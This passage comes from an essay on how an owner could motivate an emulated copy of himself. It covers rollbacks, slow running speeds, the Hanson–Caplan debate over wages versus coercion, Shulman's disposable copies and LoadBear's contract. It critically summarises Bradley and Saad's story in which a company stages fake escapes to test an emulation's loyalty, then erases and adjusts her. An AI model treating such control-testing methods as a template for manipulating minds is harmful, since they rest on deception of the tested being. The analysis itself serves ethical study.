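A rollback of that kind would also make DigiDave forget the records he sorted and everything BioDave promised him for sorting them. Schwitzgebel asks whether the restored Shriya should give lectures that she promised after the backup, and whether she should accept a Nobel prize for work she did after it. After a rollback, BioDave could make DigiDave a different offer, and if he refused, roll him back and try another. Hanson warned in 1994 that someone might use copying in a similar way, rerunning experiments on uploads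 from identical starting points to change their values. DigiDave therefore can't be sure that he is hearing an offer for the first time, even if it seems new to him.

BioDave could also keep DigiDave running, but slowly. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range. At a thousandth of ordinary speed, DigiDave would cost about a thousandth as much and would experience less than 13 days during the 35 years before BioDave's death. Throughout those years, BioDave could truthfully say that he had kept DigiDave running.

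Slowing an emulation down eventually stops saving much money. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) explains that an emulation running half as fast needs half as much computing power but just as much memory to hold its brain state. Halving the speed nearly halves the total cost when almost all of it is computing, but saves only a quarter when computing and memory cost the same, and each further halving saves less. Using Grace's figures, Hanson put the slowest sensible speed somewhere between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. Grace remarks that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". At Hanson's middle estimate, DigiDave would experience about a tenth of a second in 35 years.

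DigiDave should therefore ask for a running speed and a minimum amount of experience, not just BioDave's promise to keep him. If there are people he wants to share that experience with, he should also ask when he will get it.

### Waiting for BioDave to die

DigiDave has another reason to work, the promise that he will take BioDave's place. Whether he could is a separate problem. But even if the reward is worth having, it motivates him less if he has to wait decades for it.

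Economists often represent impatience with a discount rate. Suppose DigiDave discounts the future at 3% for each year he lives through, so that a prize a year away is worth 1/1.03 of its value today. When BioDave is 45 and his death is 30 years off, the prize is worth 1/1.03<sup>30</sup>, or 41%, of its full value.

This may still be enough to motivate a copy who is in no danger. In the earlier case where *r* is 0.8, the promise of continued existence is worth only 10 to DigiDave. If BioDave's place would be worth 100 to DigiDave on the day he got it, and sorting the records raises his chance of getting it from 10% to 60%, the promise of that place adds 0.5 × 41, or about 21. Together the two promises are worth 31, more than the 20 he loses by doing the job, so he does it. Unlike the promise of continued existence, the promise of BioDave's place can motivate a copy with a secure right to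 exist, because he has no right to that place.

The incentive works only if DigiDave doesn't run too fast. At ten times ordinary speed, he would wait 300 subjective years for BioDave to die. The prize would keep 1/1.03<sup>300</sup> of its value, or about one part in 7,000, and would add less than a hundredth of a unit to his reasons for doing the job. If BioDave ran him only one day in seven, he would wait a little over four subjective years and the prize would keep 88% of its value. If BioDave paused him for the whole 30 years, the prize would seem to arrive at once, but he would have done no work for it.

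These figures depend heavily on the discount rate. At 1%, the prize keeps 74% of its value over 30 years and 5% over 300. A perfectly patient copy wouldn't discount it at all, and some philosophers think a rational person shouldn't care less about a benefit just because it comes later. But no human has ever waited 300 years, so we don't know how patient a human mind would be over that time. DigiDave might also stop wanting the prize, because after three centuries of other work he may not care much about a house he last lived in when he was 40.

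BioDave could try to make up for the wait by putting money aside for DigiDave. At 3% interest the fund would grow about 2.4 times in 30 years, which exactly cancels the impatience of a DigiDave running at ordinary speed. For a DigiDave running ten times faster, it would have to grow by 34% a year. Hanson pointed out in Extropy that interest rates seem smaller to fast uploads, which gives them less reason to invest. He added that if fast uploads made wealth grow faster to match, market interest rates would rise with their speed. The fund might then grow fast enough in an economy full of fast uploads, but not if DigiDave were one of only a few.

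### Retirement at low speed

A fast DigiDave may also wear out before BioDave dies. Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible as they gain experience, as other complex systems do, until they can't compete with younger ones. He puts an emulation's useful career at perhaps a subjective century in MIT's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, but this is a guess, since nobody's brain has worked that long. At ten times ordinary speed, DigiDave would reach that limit in ten years, when BioDave was only 50.

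Hanson's answer is to let old emulations retire at a slow speed, which is very cheap. This would suit DigiDave's bargain well. Suppose he works for his subjective century and then retires at a hundredth of ordinary speed. He then costs about a thousandth of what he cost while working, and he experiences BioDave's remaining 25 years as three months. When he retires, the prize is therefore three subjective months away and keeps 99% of its value. On the day of the scan, it is about 100 subjective years away and keeps 5%. If he ran at full speed until BioDave died, it would be about 350 subjective years away on that day and keep about 0.003%. The incentive is still weak at the start, but it becomes strong towards the end of his career.

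BioDave could also offer retirement as a reward in itself, but its value depends on how long the world around DigiDave stays stable. Hanson warns that the collapse or upheaval of a civilization could cut a slow retiree's life short. Suppose there is a 1% chance each calendar year that a war, a bankruptcy or a fire destroys DigiDave and all his backups. On average he would last 100 calendar years. He would experience all 100 years at ordinary speed, but only about 36 days at a thousandth of that speed. Upheavals may also become more frequent than they have been historically. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions came as often on digital timescales as they have on biological ones, even an ordinary human lifetime would contain an implausible number of them.

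Slow retirees would also have less company and less influence. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, a blog post about his book, Hanson compares them to ghosts because they are slow to answer, stuck in their ways, and so little use as allies that working emulations would usually ignore them. An emulation whose career and investments went badly could keep slowing down for a very long time before it had to end. That would comfort a copy who mainly fears deletion, but it would be almost useless to one who wanted to talk with Ruth. At a hundredth of ordinary speed, he would need just over two days to hear what she could tell another human in half an hour, and she would have to be willing to speak that slowly.

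Retirement also removes BioDave's practical reason to keep DigiDave running. Once DigiDave retires, he costs a little to run, earns nothing, and has already done everything BioDave wanted from him.

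## Would owners use wages, threats or selection instead?

BioDave's two promises would do little to motivate a copy who is safe, very fast or calm about deletion. He could instead pay DigiDave, hurt him, or look for a version of him who works willingly. In 2016 Hanson and his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, argued about which of these methods firms would use on emulations.

### Caplan's case for slavery

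Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which firms copy a few excellent workers many times. In his Bet On It review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan asked why firms wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, who would serve without complaint, and why they wouldn't motivate them with pain. He argued that employers don't hurt free workers today because the workers would quit. An uploaded copy can't quit if its employer controls the computer it runs on.

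Caplan later put the argument in five steps. Most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either. Humans would at first decide whose brain to copy and what situation each copy woke up in, and without legal or moral barriers they would decide selfishly. An owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that he doesn't know how much they can do. He can find out by copying them, giving a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, and then threatening all the others with horrible pain unless they match that performance. He would have little reason to treat them better later, since kindness would become more expensive as the economy grew, and copies bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel. Caplan concluded that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in practice, with little human personality.

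Whether an owner would rely on threats alone depends mostly on what he knows about his workers. In his reply to Hanson, Caplan explained why historical slave owners often added rewards to their punishments. They didn't know how much each slave could produce, so if they set a high quota, they punished people who couldn't meet it. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine-tenths of his workers. An owner of copies could find out how much they could produce, set the quota just below that, and seldom have to carry out the threat.

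Caplan thinks this would be an excellent outcome for humans, because he doubts that emulations would feel anything. He wrote for Econlib (2016) that if they are conscious, their lives "will be hard, if not hellish".

### Hanson's oarsman

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson said that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. He thought emulations were best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, who aren't driven by pain. Caplan answered that researchers had mostly studied workers who could quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked "like dogs" under threat of death, and soon gave him a bomb.

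Hanson gives a better reply in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, an Overcoming Bias post about a man rowing a galley. If the boss can watch each oarsman, he can either whip or fine the slackers, and both methods work. If he can see only how fast the ship is moving, he has to reward or punish the whole crew together. If he learns only when the ship arrived, his information depends far more on wind, weather and luck than on any one oarsman, who may reasonably see little point in rowing hard.

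A threat is much weaker if the boss knows only when the ship arrives, which also depends on the wind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rowing hard is as bad for an oarsman as 10 units of punishment. If the boss always catches slackers, a punishment slightly worse than 10 units is enough. If he knows only the arrival time, and one man's slacking raises the chance of a late arrival from 40% to 42%, the punishment has to be worse than 10/0.02, or 500 units. The crew will also be punished on 40% of voyages even when everyone rows as hard as he can. In the earlier model of DigiDave's choice, this kind of noise brings *p* and *r* closer together. It also weakens wages, since a bonus for early arrival depends on the same wind.

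The boss also has to give something away whenever a worker knows something he doesn't. If he can't tell how strong each man is, he must set a pace that the weaker ones can manage, which is easy for the stronger ones. Economists call this gain an information rent. Caplan's tests would remove this rent, but Hanson argues that most rents in complex jobs come from the worker's knowledge of the situation in front of him. Thirty test copies could show BioDave how fast DigiDave sorts invoices, but not whether the box DigiDave opened this morning contains a receipt worth a large tax refund, or whether DigiDave will bother to mention it.

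An angry worker can sabotage the work as well as keep quiet. Hanson expects bosses to treat workers well in jobs that offer many hidden ways to do damage. He adds that the threat of pain makes it harder to think clearly.

Caplan could have answered that copying lets BioDave hand the same box to five copies and punish any who miss the receipt. This might work well for short tasks with results that can be compared. But it costs five times as much, and the copies think alike, so if one decides that nobody will notice a missed receipt, the others probably will too. It would also help little with slow work such as running a business, because each copy would soon be running a different business.

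Speed makes supervision even harder. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that an owner who checked on his workers once a day would see a typical fast emulation only once every three or four years, as the emulation experiences time. He compared this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner could appoint fast overseers, but he would then have to motivate them too.

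Stalin's nuclear scientists seem to be an unusual case, because even a boss who knows no physics can see whether a bomb explodes. Most complex work has no such test, so one nuclear programme doesn't show that terror would get good work from a lawyer or a manager.

The two men also disagree about docility. In a later post on Econlib, Caplan checked five random pages of Hanson's book and judged them about 80% wrong, largely because he expected copies to identify with their owners' interests and have little personality of their own. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted only 63% from the same remarks, and 31% without those that assumed robot-like workers. He had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and found none that favoured robot-like or tortured ones. Psychologists associate docility most strongly with neuroticism, which lowers productivity,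 but also with agreeableness, which tends to raise it. This evidence comes from workers nobody selected for this purpose, so it can't rule out a rare person who is both docile and brilliant, and an owner who could make copies would need only one such person.

### What slave owners did

*The Future of Slavery* (Overcoming Bias) summarises Hanson's reading on the economics of slavery. Owners controlled nearly everything about the slaves who rowed galleys, dug silver and picked cotton, and commonly threatened them with pain. They gave domestic slaves and those with complicated jobs more freedom over how to work, hurt them less often, and let some keep part of what they earned. A slave who saved enough might buy his freedom. In the cities of the American South, owners often took a fixed payment plus a percentage of a slave's income. Some slaves bought themselves from their owners or were bought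 by their friends, often on credit.

Hanson attributes these differences to how easily an owner can measure the work. An owner can count bags of cotton, but he can't easily tell whether a craftsman is taking care or a servant is being pleasant to guests. Hanson expects most emulations to have complicated jobs that are hard to measure, so their owners would gain little from total control and could do about as well by lending them money and collecting the debt.

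He concedes that pain plausibly raised output on plantations, and that a few jobs in an economy of emulations would probably suit full slavery too. He also admits that if the law allowed slavery and somebody enslaved one productive emulation, copies of it could fill a whole slave sector. Slave owners in the American South, by contrast, had to buy more workers or wait years for enslaved children to grow up.

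The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found several mistakes in Robin Hanson's summary. Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but they made up at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson also treated indentured servitude as temporary slavery, which Bradley Hansen says no historian he knows of accepts.

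His other corrections bear more directly on why owners kept full control. Hanson had suggested that failed credit markets might explain why owners didn't convert slaves into debtors. Bradley Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. A general shortage of credit is therefore an unlikely explanation, though slaves themselves may still have been unable to borrow. Hanson had also played down sex as a motive, saying that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Bradley Hansen replied that nobody knows the true figure, and that as many as 10% of former slaves interviewed by Black interviewers said their father was white.

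This weakens Hanson's reassurance that slavery stayed small wherever it was legal, though it doesn't refute his observation that owners treated skilled slaves differently. It also shows that owners may want power over people for reasons unrelated to output. On what pays best, Hanson has the stronger case for complex work that an owner can't easily check, and Caplan for simple or measurable work. Neither has evidence about owners who can copy a worker or roll him back, because no such owners have existed.

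Hanson also makes an argument about the people scanned. He expects the first scans to destroy the brain and the first subjects to be well-paid volunteers at the height of their careers. He argues in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that either these people see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody has to kill them against their will. A volunteer who will survive only as an emulation has a strong reason to check how the emulation will be treated before agreeing to the scan.

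### When the owner is the original

Dave's scan is nondestructive, so this protection mostly disappears. He expects to go home afterwards. If he thinks of the copy as somebody else, he may agree to conditions he would never accept for himself, and BioDave will be there to enforce them.

Selection is also much harder for BioDave than for a firm. Caplan's firm can search the population for a humble workaholic, whereas BioDave can only copy Dave. If Dave is stubborn and hates paperwork, DigiDave will be the same. BioDave could wait to be scanned until he is in a cooperative mood, or pay engineers to alter the copy, but an altered copy would be less like the man he is supposed to replace.

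BioDave starts with unusually good information about DigiDave. He knows how long Dave takes over a tax return and which of Dave's excuses are lies, without having to test thirty copies. This advantage fades as DigiDave gains experience. DigiDave also knows BioDave's passwords, his signature and the secrets he most wants to keep from his wife, and could write to the bank in a style indistinguishable from BioDave's. Hanson's warning about sabotage therefore applies much more strongly to one's own copy than to an oarsman, and torturing a copy that can impersonate its owner seems particularly unwise.

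BioDave also doesn't have to compete. A firm that treats its copies generously may lose customers to a harsher one, but BioDave won't go out of business if he gives DigiDave the weekend off. He is free to be kind, but he can also be cruel or careless without any other worker hearing about it, and he may enjoy giving orders for its own sake.

An arrangement like that of the southern cities might suit both men better than close supervision. In the earlier example, DigiDave earned 100 a day and needed 60 for his upkeep and a bearable life. If BioDave takes the other 40 and also takes anything more that DigiDave earns, DigiDave has no reason to earn it. If BioDave takes a fixed 30, DigiDave keeps 10 a day, and could save up a price of 36,500 for his freedom in ten years. Should he find a way to earn 110, he would get there in five. BioDave no longer needs to watch him, because the gains from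 extra effort go to DigiDave. (He could also free DigiDave in his will, which would cost him nothing while he lived.)

This works only if DigiDave can own money. In Caplan's scenario, "ems own nothing", and an owner can take back whatever a copy has saved. An offer to sell the copy its freedom is then just another promise the owner can break.

### Shulman's short-lived workers

Threats and wages assume that a copy wants to go on living and would rather not work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how much an owner could gain from copies who didn't mind being deleted.

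The owner saves a worker's state regularly and picks one from when she was at her best, rested and interested in the job. For each short task, he starts a copy from that state, deletes it when the task is done, and uses the computer for a fresh copy. For a longer job, he has one copy learn the background, saves it again, and divides the rest of the job among copies of the new state. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

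An uploaded worker who works eight hours a day at half her best rate does the equivalent of four hours at her peak. The same computer running fresh copies of her day and night does 24 hours' worth, or six times as much, if we ignore the time it takes to brief them. If each copy is deleted after an hour-long task, this requires 24 deletions a day, or 8,760 a year.

Owners could use the same method to improve their workers. They might teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep those that learned best as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. They could try software changes that imitate drugs or surgery, though most of these changes would probably damage the copies. They could also stage situations to find out whom the copies were loyal to, and then delete each working copy before experience changed its loyalties.

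Self-interested copies would try to escape from all this. Shulman therefore imagines "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Their motives could vary. Some might hold a view like Parfit's, on which psychological continuity matters and being replaced by last night's copy is not much of a loss. Others might think that deletion is death and accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies were there to take up her life's projects.

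Someone who began by caring only about her own future could also have a reason to make her copies devoted to each other. Suppose A is going to become B and C, and cares about them equally. B can later spare C three hours of drudgery by doing one hour herself. A selfish B would refuse, but if B cared about C as much as about herself, she would agree, and A, who counts both their hours, would get more of what she wants. So before the copying, A would train herself so that B and C would each care about the other as much as about herself. This could prevent the change of heart in the LessWrong example about the selfish person and the units of pleasure.

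However, the argument doesn't show that BioDave would get a devoted servant. If Dave cares equally about both his continuations, he will want BioDave to make sacrifices for DigiDave too, so BioDave will get much less service. If he cares mainly about BioDave, he will want the devotion to run one way, but both men will inherit whatever he teaches himself before the scan. If he learns to put the other man first, BioDave will have the same habit. He would have to learn to want BioDave to flourish whichever of the two he turned out to be, and it is hard to see how a selfish man would learn that.

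BioDave could still use the same routine. He could save DigiDave on a good morning soon after the scan and run copies from that save for only an hour each. Every copy would be 40 and fresh, none would have more than an hour to grow apart from Dave, and BioDave would never have to pay wages. But when BioDave was 70, each copy would wake up believing that Ruth was six. BioDave would have to spend much of the hour explaining the last thirty years, or save a new state after each lesson, which would give him an ageing DigiDave again.

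### Would devoted copies win?

Shulman thinks competition would favour superorganisms. If copying is cheap, owners will add workers until wages fall to the cost of renting the hardware. Suppose that cost is 10 an hour and ordinary emulations earn 10. A group whose methods make an hour of computing worth 12 can offer 11 for it. The ordinary emulations can't pay that, so they stop running, even though nobody has attacked them.

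A government might forbid these methods, but Shulman expects it would then fall behind countries that allowed them, perhaps within weeks if economies grew as fast as he thinks possible. He also imagines a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the enemy but loses 90% of its own population in the retaliation. People who care about themselves would see that as a disaster. A superorganism might be much more willing to attack, because it could run new copies of the dead once it had replaced the computers.

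Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that owners could get most of these gains from property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that its copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Farmers have long faced starvation on similar terms without forming superorganisms. He also doubted that a group could rely on brief copies of one mind without losing much of what the copies learned. If thirty copies learn thirty different jobs, nobody may know how to merge the copies, and a single copy fairly good at every job may do each one worse than a specialist.

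Hanson and Shulman agree about more than this suggests, because Hanson also expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. They differ over whether the copies need to share values. Hanson's contract has the same weakness as the paper Dave signed before his scan, because the copy who has to leave is not quite the person who agreed. But if courts or owners can enforce the contract, even frightened copies will end on schedule, and Shulman's groups will keep their advantage only where enforcement is expensive or frightened copies work badly.

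### Accepting one's own deletion

Both schemes work better if copies are genuinely calm. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, where a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer leaned towards the view that the person dies. As Shulman notes, the survey question was about a person with one successor. It didn't cover a copy who stops while his sibling carries on, and the philosophers weren't facing the procedure themselves.

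A better test is the study of Tibetan monastics, who feared death more than any other group in the study even though they denied a lasting self. An employer looking for people with this belief could hardly find any who held it more firmly. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate how connected they would be to their future selves, from 0 for completely different to 100 for exactly the same. Americans averaged 79 and the monastics 6. When the researchers asked what helped people cope with death, 95% of the monastics chose the statement that no self stays the same across time, compared with 9% of nonreligious Americans.

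A copy that will be restarted from that morning's backup loses only an hour when it is deleted, so it might be much calmer about deletion than a monk is about death, when he loses everything.

An owner with many minds to choose from doesn't need most of them to accept deletion calmly. He can tell a copy that its hour is up, watch how it reacts, and try someone else if it begs. One person who goes quietly could be copied enough times to staff a whole office. Devotion may be a more dependable reason to accept deletion than philosophy, since soldiers sometimes die for their comrades. But it is much easier to imagine someone dying for a country than for bookkeeping. For example, DigiDave might accept deletion to save Ruth's life but object strongly if it would only save BioDave an afternoon.

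Knowing the plan could also make the worker do worse work. In Shulman's example, the owner saves the worker's state when she is fresh and keen, but she may not stay that way once she remembers that she will end at eleven o'clock. An owner who can't find someone indifferent to this has a motive not to tell the worker.

### Whether selection wrongs the copies

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) includes a story set in 2080 in which a company called OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind finds that Emma handles bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation, so it keeps returning her to that state. It tests her loyalty by making her think she has escaped, and when she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. Emma can also hand parts of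 a problem to copies that exist just long enough to solve them.

OpenMind's main aim is to make Emma safe, not to save on wages, but it uses nearly every method that Caplan and Shulman discuss. Bradley and Saad argue that if Emma has moral status, meaning that her interests matter for her own sake, the company wrongs her in at least ten ways, including by destroying many distinct persons, causing suffering, deceiving and brainwashing her, and exploiting her labour. They leave open whether anyone could create such a mind ethically, but argue that anyone who tries has to avoid or justify all of these wrongs.

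OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall. Bradley and Saad answer that a benefit to one person can't make up for a wrong to another. If an owner deletes ninety-nine test copies and gives the hundredth a happy retirement, he has done nothing for the ninety-nine. This is a serious objection to making Caplan's few dozen test copies, and to BioDave's offer if he rolls DigiDave back until one version accepts it. The objection is weaker for someone who thinks all the copies are one person, but on that view the owner is torturing the same person repeatedly.

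Emma's consent is also a weak defence for the company. Bradley and Saad point out that the company shaped her until she would consent, and she couldn't have agreed to the shaping beforehand. She can't give informed consent either, because the tests depend on deceiving her. Dave is better placed than Emma, since he can read about the whole procedure before his scan and agree to it. But it's doubtful that he can agree on DigiDave's behalf, just as it was doubtful that his promise to serve could bind DigiDave.

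The hardest case for Bradley and Saad's argument would be a person who truly didn't mind deletion and knew what would happen. Nobody would need to deceive or reshape her. Bradley and Saad worry that willing servants may never get the chance to reflect on their values and change them. A copy who lives for an hour has little time for that, though she inherits the reflection her original did before the scan. If that reflection was serious and the copy still agrees, it isn't obvious that deleting her wrongs her. Very few people would qualify, and an owner who wants cheap labour has a strong motive to apply the standard loosely.

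They also reject competition as an excuse. A company that mistreats copies because its rivals will if it doesn't gives those rivals the same excuse, and helps create the race it says it fears. Shulman's prediction could still come true, even if nobody was justified in bringing it about.

Caplan's simpler defence is that emulations wouldn't be conscious and so would suffer no more than paper in a shredder. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's. Her copies go through about ten billion subjective years in the last stage of testing alone. Even at 1%, that is equivalent in expectation to a hundred million years of testing on beings who certainly matter. BioDave's experiments would be far smaller, but the same reasoning would apply to each copy he made.

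Paying DigiDave wouldn't entirely answer the charge of exploitation. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's pay could hardly be fair when she has had no adequate chance to look for other work and can't readily access the money. DigiDave's 10 a day is unfair in the same way as long as BioDave controls the computer. BioDave could fix this by letting DigiDave take his program elsewhere, but BioDave would then have to offer terms good enough to make him stay.

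## Why should the copy believe the promise?

If DigiDave can't leave, whatever BioDave offers him, whether wages, freedom, running time or the house, depends on BioDave keeping his word later. BioDave may be sincere when he makes the offer. But he has to keep his word after DigiDave has done the work, when he no longer gains anything by keeping it.

Suppose BioDave wants DigiDave to untangle the accounts of a failed business, a job worth 30,000 to him, and offers a year of leisure in return. On the earlier figures, running DigiDave in pleasant surroundings costs 60 a day, or 21,900 for the year, so BioDave would gain 8,100 if they both kept the bargain. But once he has the accounts, he can save the 21,900 by deleting DigiDave. If DigiDave expects this, he won't start, and BioDave loses the 8,100. BioDave has what economists call a commitment problem, since he would be better off if he could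 make himself unable to cheat.

### From the last day back to the first

People who expect to keep working together have a reason to be honest, because each has future business to lose. Suppose DigiDave earns BioDave 100 a day and costs 40 to run, and BioDave has promised him each evening off, which costs another 20. If BioDave cancels an evening, he saves 20, but DigiDave stops cooperating and BioDave loses the 40 he would have cleared on each later day. Let *q* be the chance, each day, that the arrangement would otherwise last another day. The later days are then worth 40*q* + 40*q*<sup>2</sup> + ... = 40*q*/(1 − *q*). This is more than 20 whenever *q* is above one third, so even a selfish BioDave will usually let DigiDave have his evening.

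But DigiDave can't trust the promise if both men know which day will be the last. On that day, BioDave has no later work to lose, so he will cancel the evening. DigiDave knows this and won't work. The day before, BioDave knows he will get no work the next day whatever he does, so he will cancel that evening too, and again DigiDave won't work. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so DigiDave never starts.

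BioDave's death has no known date, so this argument doesn't undermine his small daily promises. Even at 74, he will very probably want DigiDave's help the next day. The promise of retirement is weaker, because both men can see the end of DigiDave's useful career coming, and DigiDave will want his reward just when he has no more work to withhold. The promise that DigiDave will take BioDave's place is weaker still. BioDave can sign a will in front of DigiDave and later sign a different one, and DigiDave may not find out until after BioDave dies.

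The argument also assumes that BioDave doesn't mind breaking his word. If cheating would trouble him as much as losing 25,000, he will pay the 21,900, and DigiDave can safely do the accounts. So DigiDave needs to know how much cheating would trouble BioDave.

### What DigiDave remembers

DigiDave has better evidence about whether Dave will keep his promise than any bank has about whether a borrower will repay a loan. He remembers planning the offer, so if Dave secretly meant to cheat his copy, DigiDave knows it as soon as he wakes up. He also remembers whether Dave repaid his debts when nobody would have noticed if he hadn't.

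But Dave made most of those promises to people who could complain, sue him or stop inviting him to dinner. He could never switch off the person he had made a promise to. He also promised himself that he would exercise more or finish the canal book, and perhaps broke those promises every January without much remorse. BioDave may treat his offer as a debt if he thinks of DigiDave as another person, but as a New Year's resolution if he thinks of DigiDave as himself. DigiDave might find it comforting that BioDave sees the two of them as one man, but it could make the promise less reliable.

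DigiDave's evidence also goes out of date, because by 60 BioDave may have remarried, run short of money and become used to getting his own way. Hanson observed in Extropy that people often detect lies from unconscious signs in a face, and that uploads may have more conscious control over these signs. DigiDave has similar difficulty detecting BioDave's lies if he sees him only on a video feed that BioDave controls.

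A rollback does more damage than this, because DigiDave can't punish a broken promise that he has forgotten. BioDave can cancel the evening off, keep the day's work and restore DigiDave from that morning's backup. BioDave saves 20 and loses only what DigiDave learned that day, so the prospect of future business no longer gives him enough reason to keep his promise.

BioDave could also keep his promise to one DigiDave while secretly running nine others he never intends to reward. All ten would remember the same promise. A DigiDave who knew about the scheme but not which copy he was would have to put his chance of getting the reward at about one in ten. Hanson feared that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions of illicit copies and enslave them in hidden places, and that torturing an upload would leave no physical evidence. BioDave could make hidden copies without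 stealing anything, because he already has the file.

### LoadBear's terms

In 2015, a writer who uses the name DataPacRat worked out a contract for such a copy in the story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, which is written as a user's guide from 2040. In the story, LoadBear died in 2028, and nine years later a society had his frozen brain scanned. His running copies want to spread as many backups of themselves as possible, so they let anyone download his mind and start a new copy on certain terms.

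The owner may charge the copy for the cost of starting him, but the debt must be reasonable, and if the copy has no reasonable chance of paying it off, he must go free. The owner may not torture the copy and must allow him uncensored contact with at least one outsider on a list that includes the Canadian government and a network of other LoadBears. The owner needs the copy's consent for a rollback, which LoadBear considers much the same as deletion. He also needs consent to edit the copy's mind, unless a recognized third party confirms that the edit is necessary. Consent doesn't count if the owner got the copy drunk first. An owner who no longer wants a copy should save his state, or find someone else to keep it, and at least stop charging him interest. If the owner breaks the terms, the copy will consider himself free and probably try to move to another server.

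LoadBear gives each side reasons to comply. A new copy works because his owner could slow him down or delete him, and because other people will be more willing to run LoadBears if LoadBears have a record of keeping their word. The owner complies because a copy without outside contact has no incentive to cooperate. An owner who keeps a copy secret will also eventually have to delete him to protect the secret, and may face charges ranging from copyright infringement to genocide.

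This is fiction, so it can't tell us how real owners would behave, but DataPacRat includes details that might make a copy doubt the promise. The guide counts 2,387 running copies and another 182 who failed to check in, most of them presumably because somebody paused or deleted them. That is 7% of the known copies, and nobody can count the ones owners started in secret. The terms also let an owner run a copy as slowly as he likes. One copy lost his connection to the outside and worked for thirty subjective years before he looked for a way out, and the computer shut him down when he found one. An owner who read about him might well disconnect his own copy on purpose to keep him working.

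LoadBear's good name also belongs to thousands of copies, and each has a reason to protect it. DigiDave is one copy with one owner, who may never make another. In Extropy, Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse to deal with an upload if another copy of the same person had deliberately defaulted. That would discourage copies from defaulting, but here the original is the one likely to cheat. BioDave's friends might think less of him for deleting DigiDave, but DigiDave would no longer be able to tell them about the broken promise.

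An outside contact could expect a weekly message from DigiDave and raise the alarm if none arrived. BioDave could try to fake the message, since he writes like DigiDave and knows every password Dave ever had. (LoadBear had secret ways of recognizing himself until he let everyone download his mind.) DigiDave could invent a new password after the scan, but BioDave might start a duplicate from a save made after that and trick the duplicate into typing the password.

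### Could a trustee keep the promise?

BioDave could hand the reward to a trustee before DigiDave starts work. The trustee would hold the money and an up-to-date saved state, and would run DigiDave if BioDave deleted him. At 3% interest, a fund of 730,000 would pay the 21,900 a year indefinitely. A fund a tenth that size would be enough if DigiDave agreed to live at a tenth of ordinary speed, as long as his costs fell in proportion.

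If DigiDave gets the money whatever he does, he can enjoy his leisure and never finish the accounts, so now BioDave has to trust him. They could split the job into twenty parts, with BioDave paying in 1,095 for each. The last-day argument still applies to the twentieth part, but giving up 1,095 takes much less honesty than giving up 21,900. The trustee could also hold each payment until he had seen the work.

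The trustee might steal the money or go bankrupt during the 35 years. He could also run the saved DigiDave for his own benefit. Encrypting the save and giving the key to somebody else would help, because two people would then have to conspire to run it. If DigiDave can reach the trustee only through BioDave's computer, he can't be sure that the trustee exists. DigiDave would be safer if the trustee ran him on the trustee's computer and let BioDave send in work and receive results. BioDave then couldn't delete DigiDave, roll him back or duplicate him, so he could no longer threaten to.

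DigiDave needs legal standing to sue a dishonest trustee, or to sue BioDave. But he can't sue if he has been deleted, and after a rollback he may not know he has a claim. *The Recovery of an Undue Payment by a Manumitted Slave* (El Beheiri, 2022) discusses a Roman slave in a similar position. His master's will freed him on condition that he paid the heir ten coins. The master later freed him unconditionally in a second document, but the slave hadn't heard of it and paid anyway. DigiDave would need somebody outside to keep the current terms and tell him about them whenever he started up. If he ran at ten times ordinary speed, he would also experience a two-year lawsuit as twenty years.

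### Owing money from the first moment

LoadBear accepts that a copy may start life in debt to his owner. In LoadBear's world, renting the hardware to run a copy costs about $7,000 a year. With software that reduces his need for sleep, the copy can work about half the time, or 4,380 hours a year, so he just covers the rent at $1.60 an hour. If he earns $2 an hour, he has $1,760 a year left over. He could then clear a $10,000 debt for his creation in under six years without interest, or in about nine at 10%. At 18%, the yearly interest is $1,800, so he never clears it. The terms require a "reasonable" debt but give no figure, so the copy's chance of repaying it depends heavily on who decides what is reasonable.

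One could object that any such debt is bondage, because the copy never asked for the loan. Hanson compared uploads who refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital to children who refused to repay their student loans, but a student applies for the loan. A copy's debt is more like a bill from his parents for the cost of his birth. The lender can reply that the copy wouldn't exist without the loan, but, as with Dave's promise to serve, the copy had no chance to refuse the terms.

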